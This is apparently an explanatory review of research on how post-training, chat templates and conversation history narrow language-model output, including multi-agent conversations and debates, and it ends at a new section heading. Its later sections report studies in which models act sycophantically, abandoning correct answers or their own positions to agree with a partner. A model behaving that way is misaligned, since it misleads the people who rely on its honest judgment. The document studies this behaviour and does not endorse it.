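Early studies disagreed about how much preference training narrows a model's answers. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. That same year, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured how each step of post-training changed a model's diversity. Such comparisons were difficult because few developers released intermediate versions of their models.

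*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the open Olmo 3 family, which includes a base model and the versions saved after each training stage. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 tasks. The table shows changes in average embedding distance as percentages of the base model's diversity.

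| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Their fine-tuning examples came from two other models, whereas the Instruct examples came from more sources. Instruct training started from the narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which suggests that examples from more sources help. But retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

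These results conflict with earlier work by Liu, which *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites as evidence that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. Both findings could be right for the models each study tested. DPO had little diversity left to remove from the Think models, but it reduced diversity in the Instruct models by another 23 points.

Reinforcement learning restored a little variety in the Think models and removed some from the Instruct models. On grade-school maths, the Instruct models' loss at this stage equalled 37% of the base model's diversity, far more than the average effect. The rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a maths problem was correct, and there was no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, the Think models could again produce answers that earlier stages had suppressed.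 This is hard to reconcile with the theory that maximising reward causes collapse and the penalty resists it. Karouzos and colleagues didn't compare the same training with and without the penalty, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

The RL-Zero models may have kept the base model's variety largely because training had changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

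Training reduces diversity partly by removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On a set of Python problems, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers, but on instructions with strict format rules, 83% remained. Dhingra lists a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference training increased semantic diversity among valid answers to programming tasks, mainly because more of the answers were valid.

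Answers can also become more varied in wording while growing more alike in meaning. For short stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Larger and newer models

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a Copenhagen-led study of factual knowledge, also found less variety in larger models. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that implied each other, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic. They estimated about 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium-sized models and 720 for large ones. They suggest that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same facts. Closer fitting to post-training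 examples could produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate the two explanations because it included no base models.

Newer models generally produced a wider range of claims than older ones, with Qwen as the exception. Qiu and colleagues found that answers from the same model became more alike between 2024 and 2026, but they measured something different. A model could draw on more facts over 200 differently worded requests and still give nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same request. According to Dhingra's review, Lake and colleagues found a related pattern in which post-training made separate answers more alike, but each answer became longer and included more perspectives.

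Every model in the Copenhagen study covered fewer claims than the top Google results for the same topic. The best model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the search results. That makes GPT-5's information about 16% less varied. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, gives the difference as at least 18.7% less, but that figure is how much more varied the search results were.

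### The effect of the chat format

A post-trained model can give more varied answers if the request is formatted differently. Chat software normally wraps each message in a template, with special tokens that mark where the message begins and ends and role markers that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Nearly every post-training example uses this template.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared the full template with the bare instruction in five small post-trained models. For six tasks, including story completion and everyday questions, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts. For three other tasks, they requested 1,024 news items, travel destinations or books. They used a temperature of 1 throughout.

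The bare instruction gave higher diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama-3-8B completed short stories, the average embedding distance between its answers rose from 0.19 to 0.38. For Qwen2.5-7B's travel destinations, the entropy rose from 1.02 to 3.37. The paper calls these entropies normalised, but normalised entropies can't exceed 1, so these are probably unnormalised. If so, the effective number of destinations rose from about 3 to about 29.

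Yun and colleagues also tested two formats between the full template and the bare instruction. One kept the template's layout but replaced its special tokens with meaningless ones, which increased diversity only modestly. The other used just the plain words "user" and "assistant". Its answers were more diverse than those from the full template but much less diverse than those from the bare instruction, so even these role labels were enough to narrow the answers. Higher temperatures increased diversity with and without the template, but much less with it.

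The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same examples in different formats. Stories written from a prompt differed more when the model was trained and tested without a chat template (embedding distance 0.53) than when it was trained and tested with one (0.42). Choosing at random among several chat templates made almost no difference (0.43), so the templates' exact tokens seem to matter less than the dialogue format they share.

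Some of the extra variety may be unwanted. Without the template, a model may drift off the task or continue the instruction as if it were part of a document, and an embedding measure would count that as diversity. Removing the template from the model fine-tuned with it lowered accuracy on grade-school maths from 39% to 24%. The version fine-tuned and tested without a template scored 44%, so the loss probably came from the mismatch between training and use rather than from the missing markers themselves.

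People who run an open model themselves can leave the template out, but chat services add it automatically. When a script connects two copies of a model through such a service, both copies receive the same markers at every turn.

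## How a conversation's own history narrows what follows

In a conversation, the model's own messages become part of the text it continues. If one speaker mentions rivers, the next speaker is more likely to mention them because they are already in the context, and each further mention strengthens the effect. A preference left over from training can therefore grow during a conversation, even though the model itself doesn't change.

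The clearest measurements of this feedback concern exact repetition. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model with 750 million parameters contexts in which the same sentence appeared up to 100 times. They compared each word's probability in the later copies with its probability in the first, for example the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. Further copies raised the probabilities again, until they levelled off. The probabilities rose faster for ordinary sentences, which were already fairly likely, than for strings of random words.

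Later work found the same effect in other models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), ten copies of a sentence made another copy much more likely in every model tested, up to 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token was enough to start the effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar test on models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

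The effect is strongest when the software always picks the most likely token. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that random sampling weakens it considerably. Chat models usually sample at random, so they are less prone to repeating one sentence forever. A weaker form of this feedback could still favour a subject, a tone or a stock phrase, but these experiments tested only words and sentences.

### A worked example

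Suppose that each turn of a conversation is about either the model's own experience or gardening, with starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The odds in favour of experience are then 4 to 1. Suppose also that each turn on a subject doubles the odds in its favour. After one turn about experience, the odds are 8 to 1, so the probability of a second is 8/9, or about 0.89. The probability that all five turns of a short conversation are about experience is

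4/5 × 8/9 × 16/17 × 32/33 × 64/65 ≈ 0.64

If earlier choices didn't affect later ones, a run with an 80% chance of making the more likely choice at each turn would make it at all five turns with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Feedback from earlier choices raises that probability. It also raises the chance that two separate runs make the same choice at all five turns, from 15% to 42%.

If the two subjects instead start out equally likely, feedback raises the chance that a conversation never changes subject from 6% to 45%, but half of these conversations are about experience and half about gardening. Two runs match completely only 11% of the time, compared with 3% without feedback. Feedback therefore narrows each conversation in both cases, but it makes separate runs much more alike when training has already made one subject more likely. The doubling is an invented figure, and Xu and colleagues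 found that real reinforcement levels off.

### How a model copies from its context

Part of this feedback probably comes from induction heads. These are a type of attention head, a component of the model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat" and later reaches "The cat" again. The head matches the second "cat" to the first and raises the probability of "sat".

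In the simplest case, this takes two heads working in sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates it with the tokens A B C A B, where the model has to predict what comes next:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C now also carries information about B.
2. At the second B, the induction head looks for a position that carries information about an earlier B, and finds C.
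3. The head raises the probability of C.

The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on phrases that never appeared in training.

Researchers switched these heads off in small models and showed that the models rely on them to use patterns in their context. Larger models are more complicated. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examined individual units that become active when a model repeats itself. Their positions partly lined up with those of induction heads in Gemma-2B, but not clearly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate kind of repetition, in which attention falls on line breaks and other tokens that carry little information.

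A rival explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that nobody had compared them across a broad set of independently trained models. The two explanations may be compatible, since repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form.

### Loops that need only the last message

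Conversations can fall into a loop even without a long history. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B. Each model received only the other's latest text, with no instructions, and continued it for at most 50 tokens. They started 50 conversations from different sentences, drawn from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers, and let each model write 25 times.

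The researchers read the 50 conversations and judged that 35 fell into repetition. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and ended in a list of places the writer likes to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office. Some of the other 15 changed subject abruptly, for example to computer code.

These models had no post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause of such loops. But the set-up made loops more likely. Base models continue a text instead of replying to it, and the 50-token limit often cut messages off mid-sentence. If the last message was a list, the natural continuation was more of the list, and nothing earlier in the context suggested a different one.

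Repeated paraphrasing produces a less obvious loop. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions. In one example about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, the seventh version uses the phrase "serves as a safeguard to prevent", the eighth uses "acts as a protection to stop", and the ninth returns to the seventh's wording. This happens because paraphrasing can be reversed. If a model's preferred rewording of A is B, and of B is A, it will alternate between them indefinitely.

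To measure the pattern, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the version after round i, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, whose cycle was relatively weak, and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two paraphrases of one sentence share many characters anyway, so a high score doesn't prove there is a cycle. The better evidence is that versions two rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring ones.

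The cycle persisted when the researchers chose at random among four instructions, and when they alternated among four models. Different models therefore seem to tend toward similar wordings, so switching models may not be enough to break a loop. However, the researchers generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which removed much of the randomness. The instruction also required the meaning to stay the same, which an ordinary conversation doesn't.

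Models can keep moving if the instruction asks for change. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, gave four models 50 tasks that called for a scientific idea, then asked them to revise their answers until they had written 12 versions. Each time, the model saw only its previous answer and a short instruction. When the instruction was to make the idea "more novel and surprising", the models differed greatly by the twelfth version:

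| Model | Phrases not used in earlier versions | Cosine distance from first version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | under 9% | 0.38 |

Llama's final answers were more than 16 times as long as its first ones, but they consisted mostly of phrases it had already used.

Moving away from the first answer isn't always an improvement. Requests for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible over time, according to a model that graded them. On programming tasks, the stronger models did best on their first attempt, and their success rate often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The original problem was no longer in their context, which may explain much of that fall. None of the three studies measured how similar repeated runs from the same starting point were.

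### A thousand rounds with no topic

Kong and colleagues studied much longer conversations in which the speakers did have access to their history. They put three copies of a model in a shared conversation and told each copy that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do whatever it wanted. The copies spoke in random order each round and reacted to messages addressed to them. Each copy saw the most recent rounds and older messages that the software retrieved from a memory store. The main test ran each of five models (Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini) three times for 1,000 rounds.

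The vocabulary kept growing throughout, but the meaning moved only a little. The average cosine distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192, and there was no clear upward trend in the second half of the runs. Kong and colleagues also fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each run:

distance at round t = d × (1 − exp(−g(t − 1)))

Here d is the level where the distance settles and g is how quickly it gets there. The fitted curves predicted the distance over the last 50 rounds with an average error of 0.06, so the early part of a conversation indicated fairly well how far it would eventually move.

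The figure of 0.192 overstates how repetitive the conversations were. Each embedding combined ten rounds, or about 70 messages, which hides the differences between messages. In a separate comparison of single messages from four models, the 92nd message was on average 0.458 away from the first. So long stretches had a similar overall mix of content, but individual messages still varied. The distances do reflect meaning to some extent. Two other models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of stretches without seeing the distances, and their ratings correlated with the distances at −0.86 and −0.72.

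A topic model gives better evidence that the conversations narrowed over time. This statistical method groups words that tend to occur together, without using embeddings. The effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, while the main topic's average share rose from 71% to 84%. The Vendi score, divided by the number of texts so that its maximum is 1, fell much less, from 0.716 to 0.696.

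The evidence that separate runs resembled one another is weaker. In the 200-round tests, standard GPT-4-mini runs were about 0.29 apart at the same stage, while each had moved only about 0.12 from its own opening. For Phi-4, the figures were about 0.36 and 0.17. When the researchers grouped the stretches by their embeddings, the groups matched particular runs more closely than they matched early or late stages. So each run seems to have settled into its own region, as in the version of the worked example where both subjects start out equally likely.

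The models also remained distinct. A classifier trained on shorter runs identified which model had written each round with 97% accuracy, and its accuracy didn't fall as the conversations went on.

### The comparison with Reddit

In the six Reddit discussions that Kong and colleagues matched with model conversations, the average distance from the opening was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. The normalised Vendi scores were 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models.

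A larger comparison, with 2,000 Reddit threads, casts doubt on history as the main reason for this difference, because the difference was there by the second message, before a long history could build up. On Reddit, the second message was 0.690 away from the first, compared with 0.283 in the models' conversations. By the 92nd message the distances were 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had shrunk from 0.41 to 0.29.

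One likely reason is that many strangers often answer the same question in a Reddit thread, whereas the models were replying to one another. When Kong and colleagues adjusted the matched comparison for the number of contributors, the difference in distance from the opening fell only from 0.140 to 0.126. But this adjustment doesn't make a comment thread equivalent to a conversation among three people. A better comparison would use long conversations among small groups of people.

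### One model on its own

A conversation can settle even with only one speaker. When a single model continued its own messages for 200 rounds, the text again moved away from its opening and then levelled off. Phi-4's runs became more like one another than in the three-speaker version, as did GPT-5.6 Luna's, while the other two models showed no statistically clear change. The single-model runs also had a small vocabulary, which made their sameness easier to see.

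*Collapse Dynamics* (2026) suggests that reasoning before each reply might reduce repetition. Qwen3-8B spent none of its time in repetitive stretches when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 49% when it didn't. This is weak evidence, since there were only three runs of each kind and an AI agent wrote the report.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Kong and colleagues looked for signs that earlier text was shaping later text. They checked which words from the first 40 rounds were still in use at the end of 200 rounds. About 92% of the most common words remained, but only 17% of the rarest.

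Much of this difference would appear even if nothing were narrowing. A word that occurs on average once every 40 rounds has only about a 22% chance of appearing in any stretch of ten, so most rare words would be missing from the last stretch even if the conversation's vocabulary were stable. The researchers calculated such a baseline for the growth of the vocabulary, but not for the survival of rare words. The total vocabulary also kept growing, so new rare words were replacing the old ones.

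A test with gzip, a common compression program, is more informative. Gzip saves space by storing repeated strings only once, so a stretch of conversation takes up little extra space if it reuses earlier text. When gzip had already processed the preceding conversation, later stretches compressed better than early ones. The advantage of using a run's own history over that of another run by the same model also grew slightly. This is direct evidence that conversations increasingly reuse their own text, although gzip can't detect ideas repeated in different words.

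Kong and colleagues fed transcripts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured where its induction heads placed their attention. They looked for tokens that had appeared earlier with more than one continuation, and compared the most frequent continuation with the others. The four strongest heads placed an average of 0.214 of their attention on places where the most frequent continuation had occurred, compared with 0.129 for the others. The model also assigned the most frequent continuation a higher probability, by an average margin equivalent to odds of about 50 to 1. That continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of 759 cases.

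These results show that the heads were active in the expected way, but not that they caused the narrowing. Any good predictor would favour continuations that had appeared more often so far. A stronger test would be to switch off the induction heads during a live conversation and check whether it became more varied.

### Thirteen attempted remedies

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, usually with three runs of 200 rounds for each model and condition. In the table, "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

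| Change | Within-conversation diversity | Across-run diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing tokens** | | |
| Temperature between 0 and 2 | No gain; sharp drop in two models at 2 | No gain; sharp drop in two models at 2 |
| Limit of 1,500 tokens per message instead of 200 | No clear change | Fell in three of four models |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | No clear change | Fell |
| **Text in the context** | | |
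| Six other system prompts | No clear gain | No clear gain, and often a fall |
| No long-term memory | No clear change | Fell |
| More varied selection of memories | No clear change | Fell in two of four models |
| Unrelated passages every 30 rounds | Brief shifts only | No clear change |
| **Speakers and software** | | |
| Three different models | No clear change | Fell |
| One, five or ten copies | No clear gain | No clear gain, and a fall in some models |
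| Two other conversation programs | No clear gain | No clear gain, and a fall in some models |
| **Inside the model** | | |
| Versions with weaker safety training | No clear change | Fell in one of two models |
| Reducing the tendency to agree | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Rose early, then levelled off | Rose, but the text was nonsense |

The temperature result does not hold for every model. At a temperature of 2, Phi-4 produced gibberish that stayed very close to the conversation's opening, at a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15 at a temperature of 0. GPT-4-mini behaved similarly: its vocabulary grew about 21-fold while the distance fell from 0.11 to 0.03. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no similar drop in distance, and Kong and colleagues decline to conclude that a higher temperature generally reduces semantic diversity. Moderate temperatures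 tended to move conversations furthest from their openings, though not in every model.

The reinforcement-learning result also depends on which rounds serve as the baseline. The reward favoured messages that differed from recent ones, from those at the start of the run and from the other speakers' messages. Within-conversation diversity rose by 0.40 relative to the first ten rounds, but by only 0.09 relative to the next ten, a gain that was no longer significant. The model had quickly switched to a different kind of text and then stayed with it.

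The penalty for resembling recent messages changed two things at once, so it does not test the feedback loop in isolation. The software compared each likely next token with up to six recent messages and lowered the scores of tokens that would make the reply similar to them. It then always chose the token with the best score, whereas the standard version sampled at random. The loss of randomness might explain why separate runs became more alike, with an average distance of 0.108 instead of 0.214.

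### The explicit request for diversity

One of the six prompts told the speakers to treat their memories as a list of things to avoid. Before writing, they had to identify the main topics and style so far, then choose a direction that differed in at least three ways, such as subject, setting, characters or format. Kong and colleagues count this prompt among the failures because no model showed a statistically significant gain.

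The estimates look more promising than that result. Within-conversation diversity rose in all four models, by 0.019 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.050 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.058 for Phi-4 and 0.089 for GPT-4-mini. GPT-4-mini's increase is about three-quarters of its usual level of 0.12. With three runs per condition, even a change that large may not be statistically significant.

The four gains average 0.054, with a standard error of about 0.019, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This calculation is rough, because the prompt was singled out after the results were known and standard errors based on so few runs may be too small. Still, the data fit a modest benefit better than they fit no effect.

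With the same prompt, diversity across runs fell in three of the models, significantly so in GPT-5.6 Luna, and didn't change in Phi-4. An instruction to move on can therefore make each conversation cover more topics while every run moves on to similar ones.

Another prompt assigned the speakers the roles of explorer, critic and keeper of separate lines of thought, and asked them to keep their ideas diverse. It significantly reduced both kinds of diversity in GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. But the prompt also told the speakers to brainstorm research ideas, which gave every run the same broad subject. The drop in diversity may reflect this narrower task more than any failure of the request for diversity.

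### Whether the narrowing is unavoidable

Kong and colleagues suggest that the narrowing may come from how language models generate text, since each new piece depends on what came before. They point out that the narrowing persisted in models with weaker safety training and in a model whose tendency to agree they had reduced. Neither test rules out post-training as a cause, because all of these models had been trained to act as assistants or characters. The researchers also tried only one or a few versions of most remedies, so a different memory system or reward might work better.

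The conversations also involved no people, and the speakers couldn't look anything up. The closest test of outside input inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds, which shifted GPT-4-mini's conversations only briefly. The software added these passages to the prompt without storing them in memory, so they soon disappeared. A person's message would stay in the history, where the speakers could return to it, so we can learn little from this test about conversations that people join.

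The paper also draws on information theory, but only as an analogy. One result it cites is the data processing inequality. If each step in a chain depends only on the one before, later steps can't contain more information about the starting point than earlier steps did. But a chain can lose information about its start without becoming narrower. Someone who wanders through a city at random gradually leaves fewer clues about where they began, but covers more ground. Kong and colleagues' conversations did almost the opposite, staying close to their openings.

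Training can weaken at least the simplest form of the feedback. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences and penalised it for making each further copy as likely as the last. The model then repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text. Its tendency to get stuck on a sentence was therefore partly learned, rather than a fixed consequence of writing one token at a time. Nobody in these studies tried the same training on the subjects of a long conversation.

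## How speakers influence each other's style and conclusions

Suppose two copies of a model debate school uniforms, one told to argue for them and the other against. Without an assigned side, the model might say that each school should decide, and both speakers may drift towards that default opinion. They may also be sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whoever they are talking to. The supporter might then give way to a forceful opponent, and the debate would end against uniforms. Or the supporter might copy the opponent's style, such as its bullet points and compliments, while still defending uniforms.

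A model's default opinion pushes every run towards the same conclusion. Sycophancy makes the speakers within a run agree, but they can agree on different conclusions in different runs, depending on who gives way. Imitation makes the speakers sound alike without necessarily affecting their conclusion.

### Drift towards the default opinion

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. GPT-3.5 then played the characters in debates. A third speaker, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed the model's default opinion. Before the debate and after each round, every speaker rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing the others' ratings.

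The partisans moved towards the default speaker, who hardly moved. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default was closer to the Democratic view, so the Republicans moved further. The partisans drifted the same way when the default speaker was absent. Even two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate, which sycophancy can't easily explain because neither had a moderate partner to agree with. By contrast, Taubenfeld and colleagues cite a study in which English voters became more polarised after discussion with like-minded people.

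To change the default opinion, the researchers then fine-tuned another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers that a partisan character had given to general political questions, and repeated the debates with the original life stories. When the model was trained on Republican answers, all the speakers became less worried about climate change and more worried about illegal immigration. The characters' instructions hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that the underlying model's opinions affect how a debate ends.

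Not every model drifts like this. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested kept their assigned opposing sides over five turns when the prompt didn't specify the speakers' relationship. Some apparent drift may be error. In *Stance Drift* (2026), models that failed to preserve a position sometimes mishandled negated statements or mistook cautiously worded support for opposition.

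### Agreement with the partner

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison between models and people. The researchers put 2,788 Americans in groups of four, gave each group one of 107 controversial statements to discuss, and had each person chat with the other three in turn. Participants privately rated their agreement with the statement from 1 to 6 before and after the chats. The researchers then had models play the same people, using their demographic details, initial opinions and first public posts.

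The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among the people and by 0.34 when Llama-3.1-8B simulated them. One participant who distrusted mainstream news still distrusted it at the end, but the simulated version said it had changed its mind, and its rating went from 1 to 6. Fine-tuning the model on the human conversations reduced the average fall to 0.06.

Chuang and colleagues link the excess agreement to sycophancy because the simulated speakers moved towards their first partner's opinion more strongly than people did. But a default opinion near the middle of the scale could produce a similar pattern. A speaker who starts at 1, the lowest rating, can only have partners at 1 or above, so a move towards the middle will usually look like a move towards the partner.

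The two causes are somewhat easier to separate on questions with correct answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measures how often debaters abandon a correct answer when another speaker disagrees, and attributes the collapse of disagreement to sycophancy.

*The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports on 362 debates between copies of a small Llama model. The speakers' final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, although nobody had asked them to agree. But this score is hard to interpret as agreement, because it comes from embeddings, which can be close even for contradictory answers.

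Recent models seem to change their conclusions much less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 survey questions to groups of two or three speakers, who chose answers independently and then debated. Some groups used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The speakers' last answers matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

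Speakers told to look for common ground strongly agreed with the other's argument in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for speakers told to stress-test it. But their answers to the survey questions rarely changed. This suggests that conclusions in such debates depend mostly on the opinions the models bring to them, which would fit with Kong and colleagues' finding that reducing a model's tendency to agree made no clear difference to diversity. The survey result doesn't show that the models resist opposing views, since speakers who begin with the same answer have little reason to switch.

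### Simulated chats and human chats

Agreement also affects the tone of a conversation and what it covers. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,400 simulated chats with conversations between people. Eight models played characters with different backgrounds, usually in groups of two to eight. Neighbouring messages in the simulated chats were more alike in meaning, the tone was more positive, and words expressing disagreement or negation were rarer.

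Subjects raised early also lasted longer. In one example, a speaker mentioned a park in the first message, and the others kept discussing picnics and relaxing there without suggesting anywhere else. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, repeated themselves less than the other models and were less relentlessly positive. In further tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more positive as groups grew from five speakers to 32.

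Bian and colleagues suggest that preference training is partly responsible. In two datasets of the kind used for this training, answers that people or models rated highly were more positive than the others and closer in meaning to the request. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it.

The human conversations were all between two people, mostly strangers doing paid online tasks. Group size can't explain the whole difference, because even the simulations with two speakers were more repetitive than the human chats and nearly always more positive. The tasks may explain some of it, since the simulated speakers had a set topic, whereas people in one of the human datasets were asked to get to know each other in character, which naturally leads to more changes of subject. The comparison in *DEBATE* is fairer because the people and the models discussed the same statements.

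### Where copies of one model end up

Ko and Geiping studied style and opinion together. Their 20-turn debates covered topics such as zoos, the death penalty and free college. One speaker's instructions contained arguments for a proposal, the other's contained arguments against it, and a neutral message opened the debate. The researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and also paired different models with each other.

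The topic-adjusted embeddings of the final messages show where the debates ended. To test whether each model had its own region, the researchers compared its endpoints with those of the nearest other model:

separation score of A = average squared distance between A's endpoints and B's ÷ spread of A

Here B is the model that gives the lowest score, and a model's spread is the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The formula can be rewritten as

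separation score of A = 1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the centres) ÷ spread of A

The formula adds 1 to every score, so a score above 1 is very weak evidence of separation. Gemini Flash scored high because its spread was only 0.072, while its nearest rival's was 0.143. The squared distance between their centres was about 0.078, which gives a score of 1 + (0.143 + 0.078)/0.072, or about 4.1. Nemotron's centre was further from its nearest rival's, at about 0.115, but Nemotron scored lowest because its own endpoints were so spread out.

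The models seem to have different typical endpoints, though their regions overlap considerably. With 20 topics, chance alone would typically produce squared distances of only about 0.01 to 0.02 between the centres in these two cases.

The assigned roles don't explain the difference, because the models still moved apart when Ko and Geiping replaced the roles with a neutral instruction to discuss the topic. Repeating selected debates with new random seeds also gave comparable endpoints. The spread in the main test is across topics, though, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs on one topic differ.

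### Which models move towards their partners

The researchers next asked how far a model's endpoint moved when it had a different partner. For each topic, they drew a line from A's endpoint in a debate with its own copy to B's endpoint in the same kind of debate. They then calculated

pull on A = distance A moves along the line towards B ÷ length of the line

contraction = 1 − distance between A and B after debating each other ÷ length of the line

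For example, suppose A ends at 0 and B at 10 when each debates its own copy, but A ends at 3 and B at 6 when they debate each other. The pull on A is 0.3, the pull on B is 0.4, and the contraction is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. B moved further than A, so A has the stronger influence by 0.1.

| Model | Separation score | Own spread | Average pull towards partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
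| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.57 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Across 17 pairings, contraction averaged 23.6%, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart, to 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Some contraction is likely even without imitation, because two final messages from one debate respond to the same points, while the reference endpoints come from separate debates.

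Claude Haiku moved least and generally drew its partners towards it. The pull on the partner exceeded the pull on Haiku by 0.54 with Nemotron, 0.51 with GPT-4o mini and 0.48 with Gemini Flash, but by only 0.04 with Qwen, which is well within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, but GPT-4o mini was its only partner.

A model can also appear to yield when its partner has no influence on it. If its endpoint varies from run to run, the reference endpoint is partly luck, and a new run will tend to fall back towards the model's usual region. Some of that movement will count as movement towards the partner. With no influence at all, the expected pull on A is roughly

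run-to-run variance of A ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + squared distance between their typical endpoints)

Two models with identical ranges of endpoints would each show a pull of about 0.5. Ko and Geiping don't report the variance between runs on the same topic. If it were as large as the spread across topics, and the two models had the same typical endpoint, GPT-4.1 nano would show a pull of 0.38/(0.38 + 0.14), or about 0.73, even without any influence from GPT-4o mini. Its actual pull of 0.67 is therefore weak evidence that it yields. The evidence for Claude Haiku's influence is stronger. Haiku's endpoints are more spread out than those of Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, so chance would tend to make Haiku look like the model that yields, but the other two models appeared to yield instead.

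### Style and opinion can move separately

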